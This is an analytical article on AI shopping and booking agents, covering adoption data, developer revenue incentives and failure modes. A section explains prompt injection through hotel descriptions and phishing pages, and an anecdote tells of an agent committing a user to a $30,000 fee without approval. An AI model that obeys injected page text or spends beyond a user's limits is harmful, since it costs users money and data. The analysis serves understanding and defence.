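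Matthew Mamet, a product consultant who once ran hotel products at Tripadvisor, told PhocusWire that asking people to buy inside ChatGPT is like asking them to buy something in a library, where they came to find things out. He saw the same problem in 2015, when Tripadvisor tried to get travellers to book hotels on the site where they already read reviews. The site's excellent security made little difference to how many people booked, and a green checkmark saying the transaction was safe increased bookings more. Mamet considers trust and habit separate problems, and he expects the travel industry to confuse the two again when it introduces agents.

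Self-reported use is higher. In a survey by Feedvisor, which makes software for online sellers, more than 15% of consumers said they used ChatGPT to research products, and 10% said they had used it to make a purchase, according to Marketing Brew. The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with what Booking and Walmart saw. Respondents may have counted anything they bought after talking to ChatGPT, even if they paid on a shop's own site.

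### Interest in planning, less trust with payment

Surveys also show that people are much keener on help with planning than on handing over payment. PYMNTS reports that 70% of consumers are interested in using agentic AI for travel planning, and in another article that 23% of US consumers trust AI to handle payments. Someone can want a suggested itinerary and still prefer to enter the card number themselves. How much can be concluded from these figures depends on who answered and exactly what they were asked. Expressing interest in something free and hypothetical also takes little commitment.

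Some experiments measure delegation by having people choose whether to rely on an algorithm and paying them according to the outcome. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had participants make forecasts and offered them an algorithm that was good but visibly imperfect. People were considerably more willing to rely on it if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the permitted adjustment made fairly little difference, so people seemed to want some control over the result and to be satisfied with a small amount.

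If the same holds for agents, an approval step may both catch mistakes and make people comfortable enough to use the agent at all. A developer that removed approvals to save its users time might then lose some of them, even if the agent rarely erred. The finding is also consistent with people insisting on being asked and then approving without reading. But the experiments involved forecasting, which is very different from shopping with one's own money, and they predate today's agents by years.

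### Workers and firms

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated how much they wanted an AI agent to automate tasks from their own jobs, after considering whether they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their employment. For 46% of the tasks, the average rating favoured automation. The reason workers chose most often was to free up time for more valuable work.

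Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much human involvement they wanted in each task, on a five-point scale from none to complete. In 45% of the occupations, workers most often wanted the middle level, an equal partnership between the worker and the agent. Such a partnership would rule out handing over a task and hearing back when it's finished. The survey was conducted in the first half of 2025, before most of the agents now on sale existed, and workers who have since used a good one for a year may answer differently.

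McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published on August 25, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents (extending them beyond trials), up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

Agents could be producing gains even though the share stayed flat at 37%. The question has a yes-or-no answer, so a firm whose gain grew from $1 million to $50 million would count the same in both years. Firms that started scaling agents in 2026 may also have had too little time to see a result. Still, if agents quickly cut the cost of administrative work, some of these newer adopters would probably have noticed by now, and the share would have risen at least a little.

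*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why firms could adopt AI heavily and still see flat results for a time. It argues that most organisations use AI to speed up single tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising a document, inside a process designed for people. The draft is ready sooner but waits just as long for approval. The paper compares this with early factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout. Productivity rose sharply only when owners rearranged the factory. On this view, firms would bear the costs of reorganising before they saw the profits.

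This is a reasonable explanation of the McKinsey figures, but it could also be used to excuse almost any disappointing number for several years. The article is a perspective piece without its own survey data, and all eight contributors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI to businesses. They name programming as a field where the rearranging has begun.

The evidence for small firms is thinner. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said that small businesses using Muse report regaining one to three hours a day, according to International Business Times. These are users' own estimates, and Meta, which sells Muse, shared them within weeks of the product's launch. Some larger employers, however, have restricted what Muse can access because of security concerns, Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reports.

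### Who approved the purchase?

Sorting these figures by the kind of delegation they measure leaves very little on hands-off use.

| Figure | What it counts | Kind of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million daily users of Muse | People who used the agent for anything | Using an agent |
| Muse purchases of around $200 | Purchases made with the agent's help | Probably buying after approval |
| 504 Uber orders in a week | Orders Uber attributes to agents | Buying, with or without approval |
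| Under 1% of Booking Holdings' room nights | Bookings that began with a language model | Mostly research, with the traveller booking |
| Walmart sales inside ChatGPT | Shoppers who completed a purchase in the chat | Buying in person, through a new channel |
| 40% of large firms scaling agents | Firms extending agents beyond trials | Using agents, with unknown latitude |

None of the consumer figures separates out purchases that an agent made without asking. Muse or another agent with a loose standing instruction could be making such purchases every week, and they would look the same in a total as purchases the user had carefully reviewed.

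Missing records are one reason delegation is hard to measure. PYMNTS reports that when a purchase within an agreed budget goes wrong, there is often no record of which choices the consumer allowed and which the agent made alone. Without that record, a company couldn't publish the share of hands-off purchases.

Another reason is that many sellers don't let agents buy without a person's approval. Hopper Technology Solutions, which builds travel-booking systems for other companies, lets agents search for flights and fill a basket. Jo Lai, its head of AI products, told PhocusWire that many of its partners want a person's explicit authorisation before the agent books or pays. She said the financial institutions it works with were broadly converging on the same rule. Consumers can't show that they want unsupervised buying where it isn't available, so its absence from the data is only weak evidence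 that nobody wants it.

The clearest measurement of people reducing their oversight is still the fall in human review at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Even there, the developer who submitted a change may have read it before submitting it.

### Distrust, blocked access and habit

Many people say they are interested in letting an agent buy things for them, but very few do. The most common explanation is distrust. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that consumers worry about giving an agent unlimited access to their credit cards and need to believe its decisions are sound. He added that a little buyer's remorse would put them off.

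The survey figure suggests that distrust is only part of the explanation. If 23% of American consumers trust AI to handle payments, that is about 60 million adults. Muse had just over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada, or roughly one for every thirty adults, and perhaps a quarter of those account holders had shopped with it. Many more people therefore say they trust AI with payments than have used Muse to shop. Distrust also didn't stop millions of people from signing up for Muse, despite its poor reputation for privacy. AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* says that privacy concerns haven't hindered its adoption. However, saying in a survey that one trusts AI carries no risk, and some of those 60 million might hesitate at a real checkout.

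Blocked access explains some of the gap. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* reports that Amazon has blocked Muse, while PayPal, Shopify, Stripe and Ticketmaster allow it. Many Americans would send an agent to Amazon first. But Uber welcomes agents and still got only four rides, and Walmart put its products into ChatGPT and sold relatively few. PYMNTS likewise concludes from Instant Checkout, which OpenAI has since closed, that signing up merchants doesn't mean shoppers will buy inside an agent.

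Poor performance is harder to separate from distrust, because a person who expects an agent to book the wrong hotel is predicting that it will perform poorly. Rothschild and colleagues say the main obstacles are missing arrangements for accountability, websites built for humans, and established firms' weak incentive to redesign a business that still makes money, rather than the capability of the models. But they also write that agents make more errors when they have to use such websites, and a customer with the wrong booking hardly cares whether the model or the website caused it. We can't tell these causes apart from the usage figures. A user who gave up on Muse in the first two weeks may have found it unreliable or run out of things to ask.

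For everyday orders, the small time saving seems a better explanation than any of these. Someone who can order through an app in 50 seconds has little reason to use an agent, even one they trust and that works well. If this explanation is right, use should rise with the effort a task takes, which distrust alone gives no reason to expect. Shopping's lead over other uses of Muse fits that pattern. The low figure for hotels fits it less well, since comparing hotels is slow work, but Booking's customers may use AI for the comparison and then need only a minute or two to book. Schmitt mentions an even simpler reason, that many people enjoy shopping by hand.

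These early numbers could overstate or understate how much people will delegate once agents are no longer new. Many of Muse's users in October were trying out a new app, and some will have stopped using it by spring. But people may also need months to learn which errands they can safely leave to an agent, and Zuckerberg said that the earliest users were becoming more likely to stay, according to Asianet Newsable. Khosrowshahi called agent bookings very early and hoped they would grow. He counted about eight large AI assistants on the market, thought there could soon be more than ten, and said all the major providers were already talking to Uber.

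## How do developers earn money from agents?

Few purchases go through agents so far, but developers already pay for the computing each task uses. They can recover that cost through a transaction fee (a charge on each purchase the agent completes), a flat subscription, a charge for usage, or advertising. The last two columns of the table are inferences from who pays and for what, not measured effects.

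| Revenue model | Who pays | What it rewards | What approval steps do to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction fee | Usually the seller | Completed purchases, especially large ones | Each step that loses a sale loses the fee |
| Flat subscription | The user | Keeping subscribers and running the agent cheaply | Mixed. They annoy users but also limit how much work users hand over |
| Charge for usage | The user | Long runs | They slow the agent down, so it does less billable work |
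| Advertising | Sellers | Steering the user's choice | They may give the user a chance to notice a better option |

Most developers combine several of these, as Meta plans to do with Muse.

### Muse is free because Meta expects sellers to pay

At Meta's Connect conference on September 23, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Muse would be free "for a huge number of tokens", the small pieces of text developers use to measure a model's work. He expected Meta to profit later from a small fee on transactions, International Business Times reports. On the October earnings call, he added that businesses would pay the fee (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Consumers pay only if they want more tokens or more advanced models. At the launch, Arab News reported prices of $20 and $100 a month for heavier use.

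The free tier is expensive to provide. Each Muse agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, so it can keep working while its user is away. Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026) quotes Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, as saying that "expanding its user base will require significant investment". She also expected Meta's computing to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter capital spending of $34.9 billion and free cash flow of negative $2.1 billion. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show what Muse costs.

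Zuckerberg doesn't want to charge everyone at the start because he wants to establish a "Muse network" first, and he thinks the agent will be more valuable once many people and businesses use it, Global News reports. In this network, a customer's agent would talk to a shop's agent instead of clicking through the shop's website. But when the analyst Mark Mahaney asked about Muse's higher costs, Zuckerberg said Meta would work on making money "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*.

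Zuckerberg also expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Facebook and Instagram, which he said earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user. If that means $300 and Meta's fee is 3%, a user who never subscribes would have to spend $10,000 a year through Muse to bring in as much, or make 50 purchases at the reported average of $200. That is a lot to buy through one app, though a family that used it for holidays, appliances and groceries might spend that much. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year without any purchases.

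Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, expects most users to stay on the free tier. In *Meta’s Muse $20 vs $100 AI plans*, Ghosh cites a Motley Fool calculation that 5 million subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $1.2 billion a year, about 0.5% of Meta's revenue. At $100 a month, they would bring in $6 billion. Muse had only about 10 million accounts of any kind in October, so most of the money would have to come from fees or from many more users.

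Banks' forecasts of Muse's revenue vary widely. The Daily Upside reports that Deutsche Bank's Benjamin Black forecast between $2.4 billion and $36 billion for 2030, while Citi predicted $27 billion. If all the revenue came from a 3% fee on $200 purchases, Black's low figure would require 400 million purchases a year and his high figure 6 billion. Both banks have a financial interest, since investment banks can earn fees when companies raise money, and Meta has created a new class of shares to help fund its AI spending. Bank of America's analysts expected Muse to use computing capacity without bringing in revenue through at least 2027, while Li expected Meta's AI businesses to begin adding revenue in 2027.

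### What a transaction fee rewards

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 purchases of $200 each, and its developer takes 3%. If every purchase goes through, the developer earns $6,000. If the agent has to ask first and 150 users decline or never answer, the developer earns $5,100. The approval step costs the developer $900, and the 150 users keep $30,000. Many of them didn't want the product, while some did but missed the notification, and the developer loses $6 on each user in both groups.

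A refund rule would change this incentive. If the developer has to give back its fee whenever a customer returns the product, an unwanted purchase may earn it nothing. But people keep many things they regret buying, and some purchases, such as non-refundable airfares, can't be returned. Letting the developer keep its fee after a refund would be worse for users, because the developer would profit even from purchases that its agent got plainly wrong.

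The fee doesn't always give developers a reason to ask for fewer approvals, since some people will use an agent only if it asks before it pays. In this example, a free user who makes ten $200 purchases a year is worth $60 a year to the developer. If one bad purchase drives that user away, the developer loses as much each year as it would from ten abandoned purchases. The risk that developers ask for too few approvals is greater where users don't notice the mistake or have no alternative.

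Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, has also spoken of taking a fee when Muse saves a user money, according to International Business Times. If Muse cuts a cable bill by $85 a month, a 10% share of the first year's saving would be $102, far more than a 3% fee on an ordinary purchase. A fee on savings brings the developer's interest closer to the user's, but it also rewards savings that look better than they are, such as a cheaper insurance policy with less cover. Somebody also has to decide what the user would have paid without the agent.

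A shop can afford a 3% fee on a sale to a customer it wouldn't otherwise have had. But if a regular customer tells Muse to reorder the usual coffee, the shop pays the fee on a sale it would have made anyway. Sunny K S notes that merchants will have to distinguish additional sales from the rest. Shops therefore have a reason to resist fees even when an agent sends them many orders.

### Instant Checkout's fee

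OpenAI tried a transaction fee a year before Meta announced one. Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, let ChatGPT users tap "Buy" under a suggested product and confirm the order without leaving the chat. OpenAI said merchants would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and the service would be free for users. In *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout*, Forrester compared the arrangement to an affiliate network, in which a website earns commission for sending buyers to shops, and thought it would let OpenAI put off selling ads.

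OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. OpenAI said the first version lacked the flexibility it wanted, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026). Merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* points out that sending shoppers back to a merchant's website makes ChatGPT a source of referrals, as search engines have always been.

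Outside accounts describe more basic problems. PhocusWire reported at launch that more than a million Shopify merchants would be available soon, but only about 12 went live, according to The Keyword. It adds that shoppers preferred familiar sites where they had already saved their payment details. OpenAI also hadn't built a system for collecting sales tax in different states. Spree Commerce's *OpenAI Just Blinked* reports that Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, blamed the AI companies for the small number of merchants.

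It's hard to say how much the fee itself contributed. Spree Commerce, which sells software for online shops, says the fee was 4%, on top of what merchants already paid for card processing, and that Google and Microsoft charged nothing for similar services. That would discourage some merchants. But only a dozen Shopify merchants were live, too few to show much about what the others would have paid. Walmart did take part, and its problem was that too few visitors bought anything.

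Similar attempts had failed before. PhocusWire reports that Tripadvisor, Kayak and Google all tried to take travel bookings on their own comparison pages, and Google closed its version in 2022. Meta ended checkout inside Facebook and Instagram in 2025. Muse's early shopping figures look better, but those shoppers arrived before Meta started charging sellers.

OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its Dots agents pay with a saved card. OpenAI isn't taking a share of these purchases at first but could later, according to Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026). Users must approve each purchase with a security check, such as a fingerprint scan. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending,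 category or time.

OpenAI plans to reduce approvals for a service on which it doesn't yet earn a fee. It currently loses no commission when a user abandons a purchase, so convenience or the hope of a future fee may better explain the plan. Developers may therefore have reasons other than transaction fees to let agents do more without approval.

### Subscriptions and the cost of a busy agent

When OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, consumers needed a Pro plan at $100, $200 or $500 a month to get a Dot. Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you* says the plan includes one Dot, and talking to it is free, but its work counts against the subscriber's monthly limit. OpenAI also intends to sell additional Dots, faster Dots, and Dots that can do more work per month. By December, subscribers to the $20 plan could create a Dot at no extra cost.

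With a flat price, the developer earns the same whether a subscriber's agent runs one errand or a hundred. Suppose each errand costs the developer 40 cents in computing. In the earlier example, a user with one spare hour a week could supervise four errands that require approvals or start thirty that don't. Four errands cost $1.60 a week, and thirty cost $12. After two weeks, the user who starts thirty a week has cost the developer $24, which is more than the $20 monthly fee.

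Under a flat subscription, approval steps that slow a user down can save the developer money, whereas under a transaction fee they can cost it money. The developer also has reason to spend less on each errand, perhaps by using a smaller model or comparing five hotels instead of twenty, and the user may never find out which hotels the agent skipped. But subscribers who get little done will cancel, so the developer can't slow them down too much. If a mistake makes someone cancel a $20-a-month plan, the developer loses $240 a year, equal to 40 of the $6 fees in the earlier example.

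OpenAI seems to face this pressure. FrenchWeb's *Derrière les Dots, OPEN AI recadre ses prix* reports that Sam Altman said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its Pro plan because people used it more than expected. According to the article, OpenAI's spending on inference (running its models for users) quadrupled in 2025, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. The article also links attention to cost, because each subscriber uses more computing as OpenAI reduces the human time needed to start and follow a job.

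On the day it introduced Dots, OpenAI also cut the usage allowance of its $200 plan. Engadget's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier* reports that the allowance in Codex and Work, two tools that carry out longer jobs, fell from 20 times that of the $20 plan to 10 times. The new $500 plan had the highest allowance. Limits like these make a flat subscription partly a charge for usage, because heavy users have to move up a tier.

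A developer that charges for usage avoids losing money on heavy users, but earns more when the agent takes more steps. An agent that takes sixty rounds of looking and clicking to book a hotel can earn its developer twice as much as one that takes thirty, and few users could tell whether the extra thirty were necessary. The developer also earns nothing while the agent waits for approval, so it would gain from users supervising the agent less, provided they kept paying for the results.

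Competition should limit this sort of padding, since users can compare bills even if they can't judge the work. On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said performed nearly as well as its top model in areas like coding and computer use at a fifth of the price. A company that profited only from long, expensive runs would have little reason to offer that. Cheaper runs may still lead to larger bills, because people tend to ask for bigger jobs once the agent can do them.

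Shahidi and colleagues argue that developers may struggle to charge a percentage commission. Human agents, such as estate agents, often take a share of the price because the best of them are scarce and a large commission makes them work harder. But developers can copy software at almost no cost, and an AI agent doesn't need a commission to motivate it. This points to lower prices, although people might pay more when the stakes are high if extra computing power makes an agent perform better. Once extra computing power stops helping much, Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be priced like search engines and social media. Agents might be free with advertising, come bundled with a phone or a delivery service, or have a limited free version alongside a paid one.

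### Can the agent's recommendation be for sale?

Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion third-quarter revenue. In *Meta free-agent economics*, Neely (2026) predicts that sponsored recommendations, preferred merchants and transaction fees will help pay for Muse. This is a business adviser's opinion, and the plan Zuckerberg described on the October call included only fees and subscriptions. But agents threaten ordinary advertising. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents that browse for their users to be much less susceptible to exaggerated claims and similar tricks. If so, a seller might get more for its money by paying the agent's developer than by advertising to the user.

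A transaction fee can have the same effect if sellers pay different rates. In the Lisbon example, the central hotel costs $630 for three nights and the one near the metro costs $450. At a flat 3%, the developer earns $18.90 from the first and $13.50 from the second, a difference too small to justify annoying a user. If the central hotel offers 10% and the other still pays 3%, the developer earns $63 from the central hotel, nearly five times as much as from the cheaper one. The agent could steer the user toward the central hotel without lying, by listing it first and mentioning the evenings in the old town.

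Asking for the user's approval offers only limited protection here. A user asked to approve $630 for the central hotel can see the price but not the commission or the hotels the agent left out. A shortlist with the reasons for each choice would help more.

OpenAI said in 2025 that its product results were "organic and unsponsored" and that the merchant fee didn't influence them, an assurance Fortune (2025) also reported. But OpenAI collected that fee, and shoppers had no easy way to check its claim. Shahidi and colleagues treat steering as a risk and don't measure how often it happens. Osmonbekov likewise raises the possibility that Muse could give Meta greater influence over which sellers people find.

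A good way to test whether commission affects an agent's choices is to repeat the same request many times, changing only the commission. Data on where people buy isn't enough, because Amazon blocks Muse and Walmart has integrated with it, so Muse's users would probably buy more from Walmart even if Meta ranked every shop fairly. Developers can also have financial interests other than commission. According to Forrester, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep Amazon happy whether or not Amazon ever pays it a fee, though this isn't evidence that OpenAI's agents favour Amazon.

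### Whose agent is it?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent from a "bowling-shoe" agent. A user takes a bring-your-own agent from one website to another, for example by using the same assistant at Walmart and Amazon. A bowling-shoe agent comes from the platform where the transaction takes place, like shoes borrowed at a bowling alley.

An agent borrowed from a platform needs little setup and can use the platform's own data, such as live stock levels or past orders, so it may do the job better on that site. But it may not consider products elsewhere, and the platform can make it favour whatever earns the platform most. An agent the user brings can compare shops and remember the user's preferences from one shop to the next, though a platform may slow it down or block it. Platforms save on computing when customers bring their own agents, but they lose information about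 those customers and the chance to steer them.

To Walmart, Muse is an outside agent brought by the customer. But Meta also wants to run the network where customers' agents meet businesses' agents, and to charge the businesses for sales. If that works, Muse will resemble a platform's own agent, and Meta will have the same incentive as other platforms to favour the sellers that pay it. PhocusWire quotes the travel analyst Mike Coletta as saying that agents will need a level of neutrality to earn consumers' trust.

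A user who suspects their agent of favouring certain sellers can switch to another, but switching gets harder the longer they have used the first one. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that Dots remember a person's preferences from past ChatGPT conversations and work with more than 10,000 plugins. A new agent would start without most of these preferences and connections. If the user has connected twelve accounts and needs five minutes to reconnect each one, switching takes an hour, worth $30 at the rate used in the earlier examples. If the new agent saves them $2 a month, they need 15 months to recover the $30, without counting the mistakes it makes while learning their preferences.

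Memory can cause problems even for users who stay. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that people can't delete individual memories from a Dot, although they can ask it not to use certain information. To clear what it has retained, they have to delete the whole Dot. Someone who wants to remove one medical detail may therefore leave it there, because deleting the Dot would also erase everything useful it has learned.

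This lock-in weakens the main check on every revenue model by making it harder for users to leave. A developer can charge sellers more or steer users further if those users won't leave over a few dollars. Lock-in also has some benefits, because an agent that has worked for the same person for a year can make more choices correctly without asking, and a developer that expects to keep a customer for years has more to lose from one disastrous purchase.

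Common technical standards could make it easier for users to switch agents. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a set of rules for how customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. If rival agents can use it on equal terms, a user could leave Muse and still reach the same shops. Moving the agent's memories and the user's saved preferences would be a separate problem, and Meta has little commercial reason to make that easy.

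## What goes wrong when an agent acts unsupervised?

When a developer removes approval steps, it removes a lot of protection against some failures and very little against others. An agent can make a plain error, such as booking the wrong date, or follow the request exactly and still miss what the user meant. A seller or a criminal can manipulate it. It can also serve its user well and harm somebody else.

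### Plain errors

In November 2026, the travel magazine Afar asked Google's Gemini agent to find a nonstop flight from the Washington, D.C., area to Cancún. The agent clicked through Google Flights for 21 minutes and proposed a $767 JetBlue fare. Google's AI Mode, a search tool that leaves the booking to the user, found a fare $138 cheaper in under ten seconds. Muse found the cheaper fare too, in three minutes. One search on one route isn't enough to rank the three products. Gemini stopped for the traveller's details and again before paying, so its user couldn't leave it to work in the background, where its slowness might not have mattered.

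A user who approved Gemini's proposal would still have overpaid by $138. The approval step showed a plausible price of $767 but not the $629 fare that the agent had missed. To catch this kind of error, the user needs something to compare the proposal with, and here a ten-second search would have been enough.

The consultancy Bain & Company tried to book flights with several European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies. It used browser agents, the travel agencies' own plug-ins, and model-generated airline links. It counted an attempt as successful if the tool reached the payment page, but no tool did so reliably. Browser agents got stuck on date pickers and fare menus, sometimes for 10 to 20 minutes, before sending the user to another site. Security checks such as CAPTCHAs and two-factor logins also stopped them. The travel agencies' sites worked better than the airlines',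 so part of the problem lies with websites built for people.

A stalled booking wastes the user's time but not their money, while an agent that finishes the job wrongly can do more damage. Afar contrasts an unrequested jar of sauerkraut in a grocery order with a non-refundable ticket to Lansing, Michigan (LAN) instead of Los Angeles (LAX). The sauerkraut costs the user a few dollars, but the ticket may cost hundreds. An approval step before payment should catch the wrong airport, especially if it shows the city's name as well as the airport code.

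### How small errors add up over a long task

Agents can be very reliable at a single step. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had models choose one of eight products on a mock shopping page. When the request named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models tested, from mid-2025, almost never chose wrongly in 50 trials per task and product category. But this shopping task involved only one decision on one screen, and booking a flight can take dozens of decisions.

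If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent makes at least one mistake in about 26% of 30-step bookings (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26).

| Correct at each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

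To complete 99% of 30-step bookings, the agent would have to get about 99.97% of its steps right, which allows one mistake in roughly 3,000 steps.

In practice, an agent can notice a wrong click and go back, so a mistake needn't ruin the booking. Mistakes also aren't independent, because they cluster on certain websites. Suppose one booking in ten involves an awkward site where the agent gets 10% of its steps wrong, and it makes no mistakes anywhere else. The average is still one mistake per 100 steps, but about 90% of bookings now succeed, because the agent completes all the easy ones and about 4% of the awkward ones. Someone who tests the agent only on easy sites won't find out how often it fails on awkward ones.

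The share of failures that the user notices also matters. In the earlier Lisbon calculation, hands-off booking was cheaper than booking with approvals only if fewer than about 2.1% of bookings ended in a $400 mistake. Suppose 26% of bookings fail, but nine in ten of these failures are obvious, such as a frozen page. Then 2.6% of bookings end in a hidden mistake, which is above the threshold, so the approval steps are worth keeping. A developer could reduce hidden mistakes by getting the agent to stop when something looks wrong, even if the model gets no better at booking.

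### The $30,000 speaking slot

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny start-up in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent worked while he slept, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026). CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that the agent got him a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford.

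The agent did what Heyneman had asked for, but he presumably had a price limit in mind that it either didn't know about or didn't follow. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. A more capable agent wouldn't necessarily have avoided the problem, because it might have got the expensive slot sooner.

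A spending limit would have prevented this, as would an approval step that showed the $30,000 fee. But the agent would have had to wait for approval until Heyneman woke up, and a cheaper slot might have gone to someone else in the meantime. Whether a user can get out of such a commitment depends on the other party. An organiser that lets a speaker withdraw has a gap in its programme and bears part of the loss.

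Lee said that his company, Tasklet, doesn't recommend agents for shopping yet and called them "fundamentally hard to trust". Tasklet sells to businesses, so it has less to lose from this warning than a company like Meta would. Still, sellers of agents don't usually advise people against giving agents money to spend.

### Instructions hidden in a web page

Prompt injection is text placed in a page or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has to work out which parts to obey. If a hotel's description tells all booking agents to choose that hotel, a human reader would find this odd and ignore it, but an agent may follow it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) includes prompt injection among the tactics that businesses might try on agents, along with fake awards, invented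 customer numbers and scare stories about competitors.

Agents can also fall for ordinary fraud. Bretton Auerbach, founder of a New York start-up, told CBS News that an agent sent to buy something could end up on a phishing site, a fake website that steals data, and enter the user's card number because the page asks for it. Payment credentials that hide the real card number from the model would reduce this risk, but they don't protect the user's emails or documents, which a manipulated agent could also give away.

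The user bears the loss first, though a bank or a shop may end up paying some of it. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment and a user can change a stolen password, but once a thief has read a private email, the exposure can't be undone.

Approval steps are less reliable here than for the speaking slot. If the manipulated model also writes the approval request, a payment to a fraudster may appear there as a payment to the hotel. Separate software could fill in the payee and amount from the transaction itself, which would be safer. Approval before payment also doesn't protect a user whose agent sends private data to a stranger without buying anything.

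### Which product does an agent pick?

Sellers can influence an agent's choice without hiding instructions or breaking any rules. Allouah and colleagues created 500 versions of their mock shopping page for each of eight kinds of product, such as staplers and washing machines. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, and tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so they could measure how much each one changed the models' choices.

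The analysis used a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score. The chance that the agent picks a product is proportional to e raised to that score. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of being picked by about 2.9. The table shows how each change affects the chance of picking a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

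| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models were less likely to choose products with a sponsored tag, which fits Shahidi and colleagues' expectation that ordinary advertising will work less well on agents. But the platform awards the "Overall Pick" tag and could use it to steer agents it doesn't own. Position also mattered. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller in the top row could charge roughly twice as much as one in the bottom row and have the same chance of a sale. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could charge about 17% more.

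Sellers could also gain by rewording their listings. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. This made no significant difference in three-quarters of the cases, but in the rest the product's share of purchases rose by as much as 23.6 percentage points.

Because of these biases, the user gets a somewhat worse or more expensive product, and honest sellers further down the page lose sales. The user can return most products, but has no reason to return one that seems fine. Approval steps would catch very few of these purchases, because a user who sees a decent stapler at a normal price will approve it.

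Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When the prompt also told them to prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price and the "Overall Pick" tag influenced them less. So telling an agent what the user cares about probably helps more than warning it about its biases.

These results may exaggerate the problem for current agents. The models are more than a year old, and Allouah and colleagues deliberately left preferences out of the basic prompt. They also didn't run the same test on people, who tend to favour the top of a page as well. But the biases can change without warning. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Anyone testing whether commissions sway an agent would therefore have to repeat the test after every update.

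Bansal and colleagues studied what happens when businesses use agents too. In their simulated market, customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for an order. A customer gained only if the order met every requirement, and the gain was the order's value minus its price. Some models came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches. But every model tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

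The agents did worse when they had more options. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. This undermines one of the main reasons for using an agent, that it can compare far more offers than a person would. *Magentic Marketplace* used artificial data and models from 2025, however. A developer might also fix part of the problem by making the agent wait for several offers. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which agents that negotiated with each other also sometimes spent too much.

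### A stranger at the door

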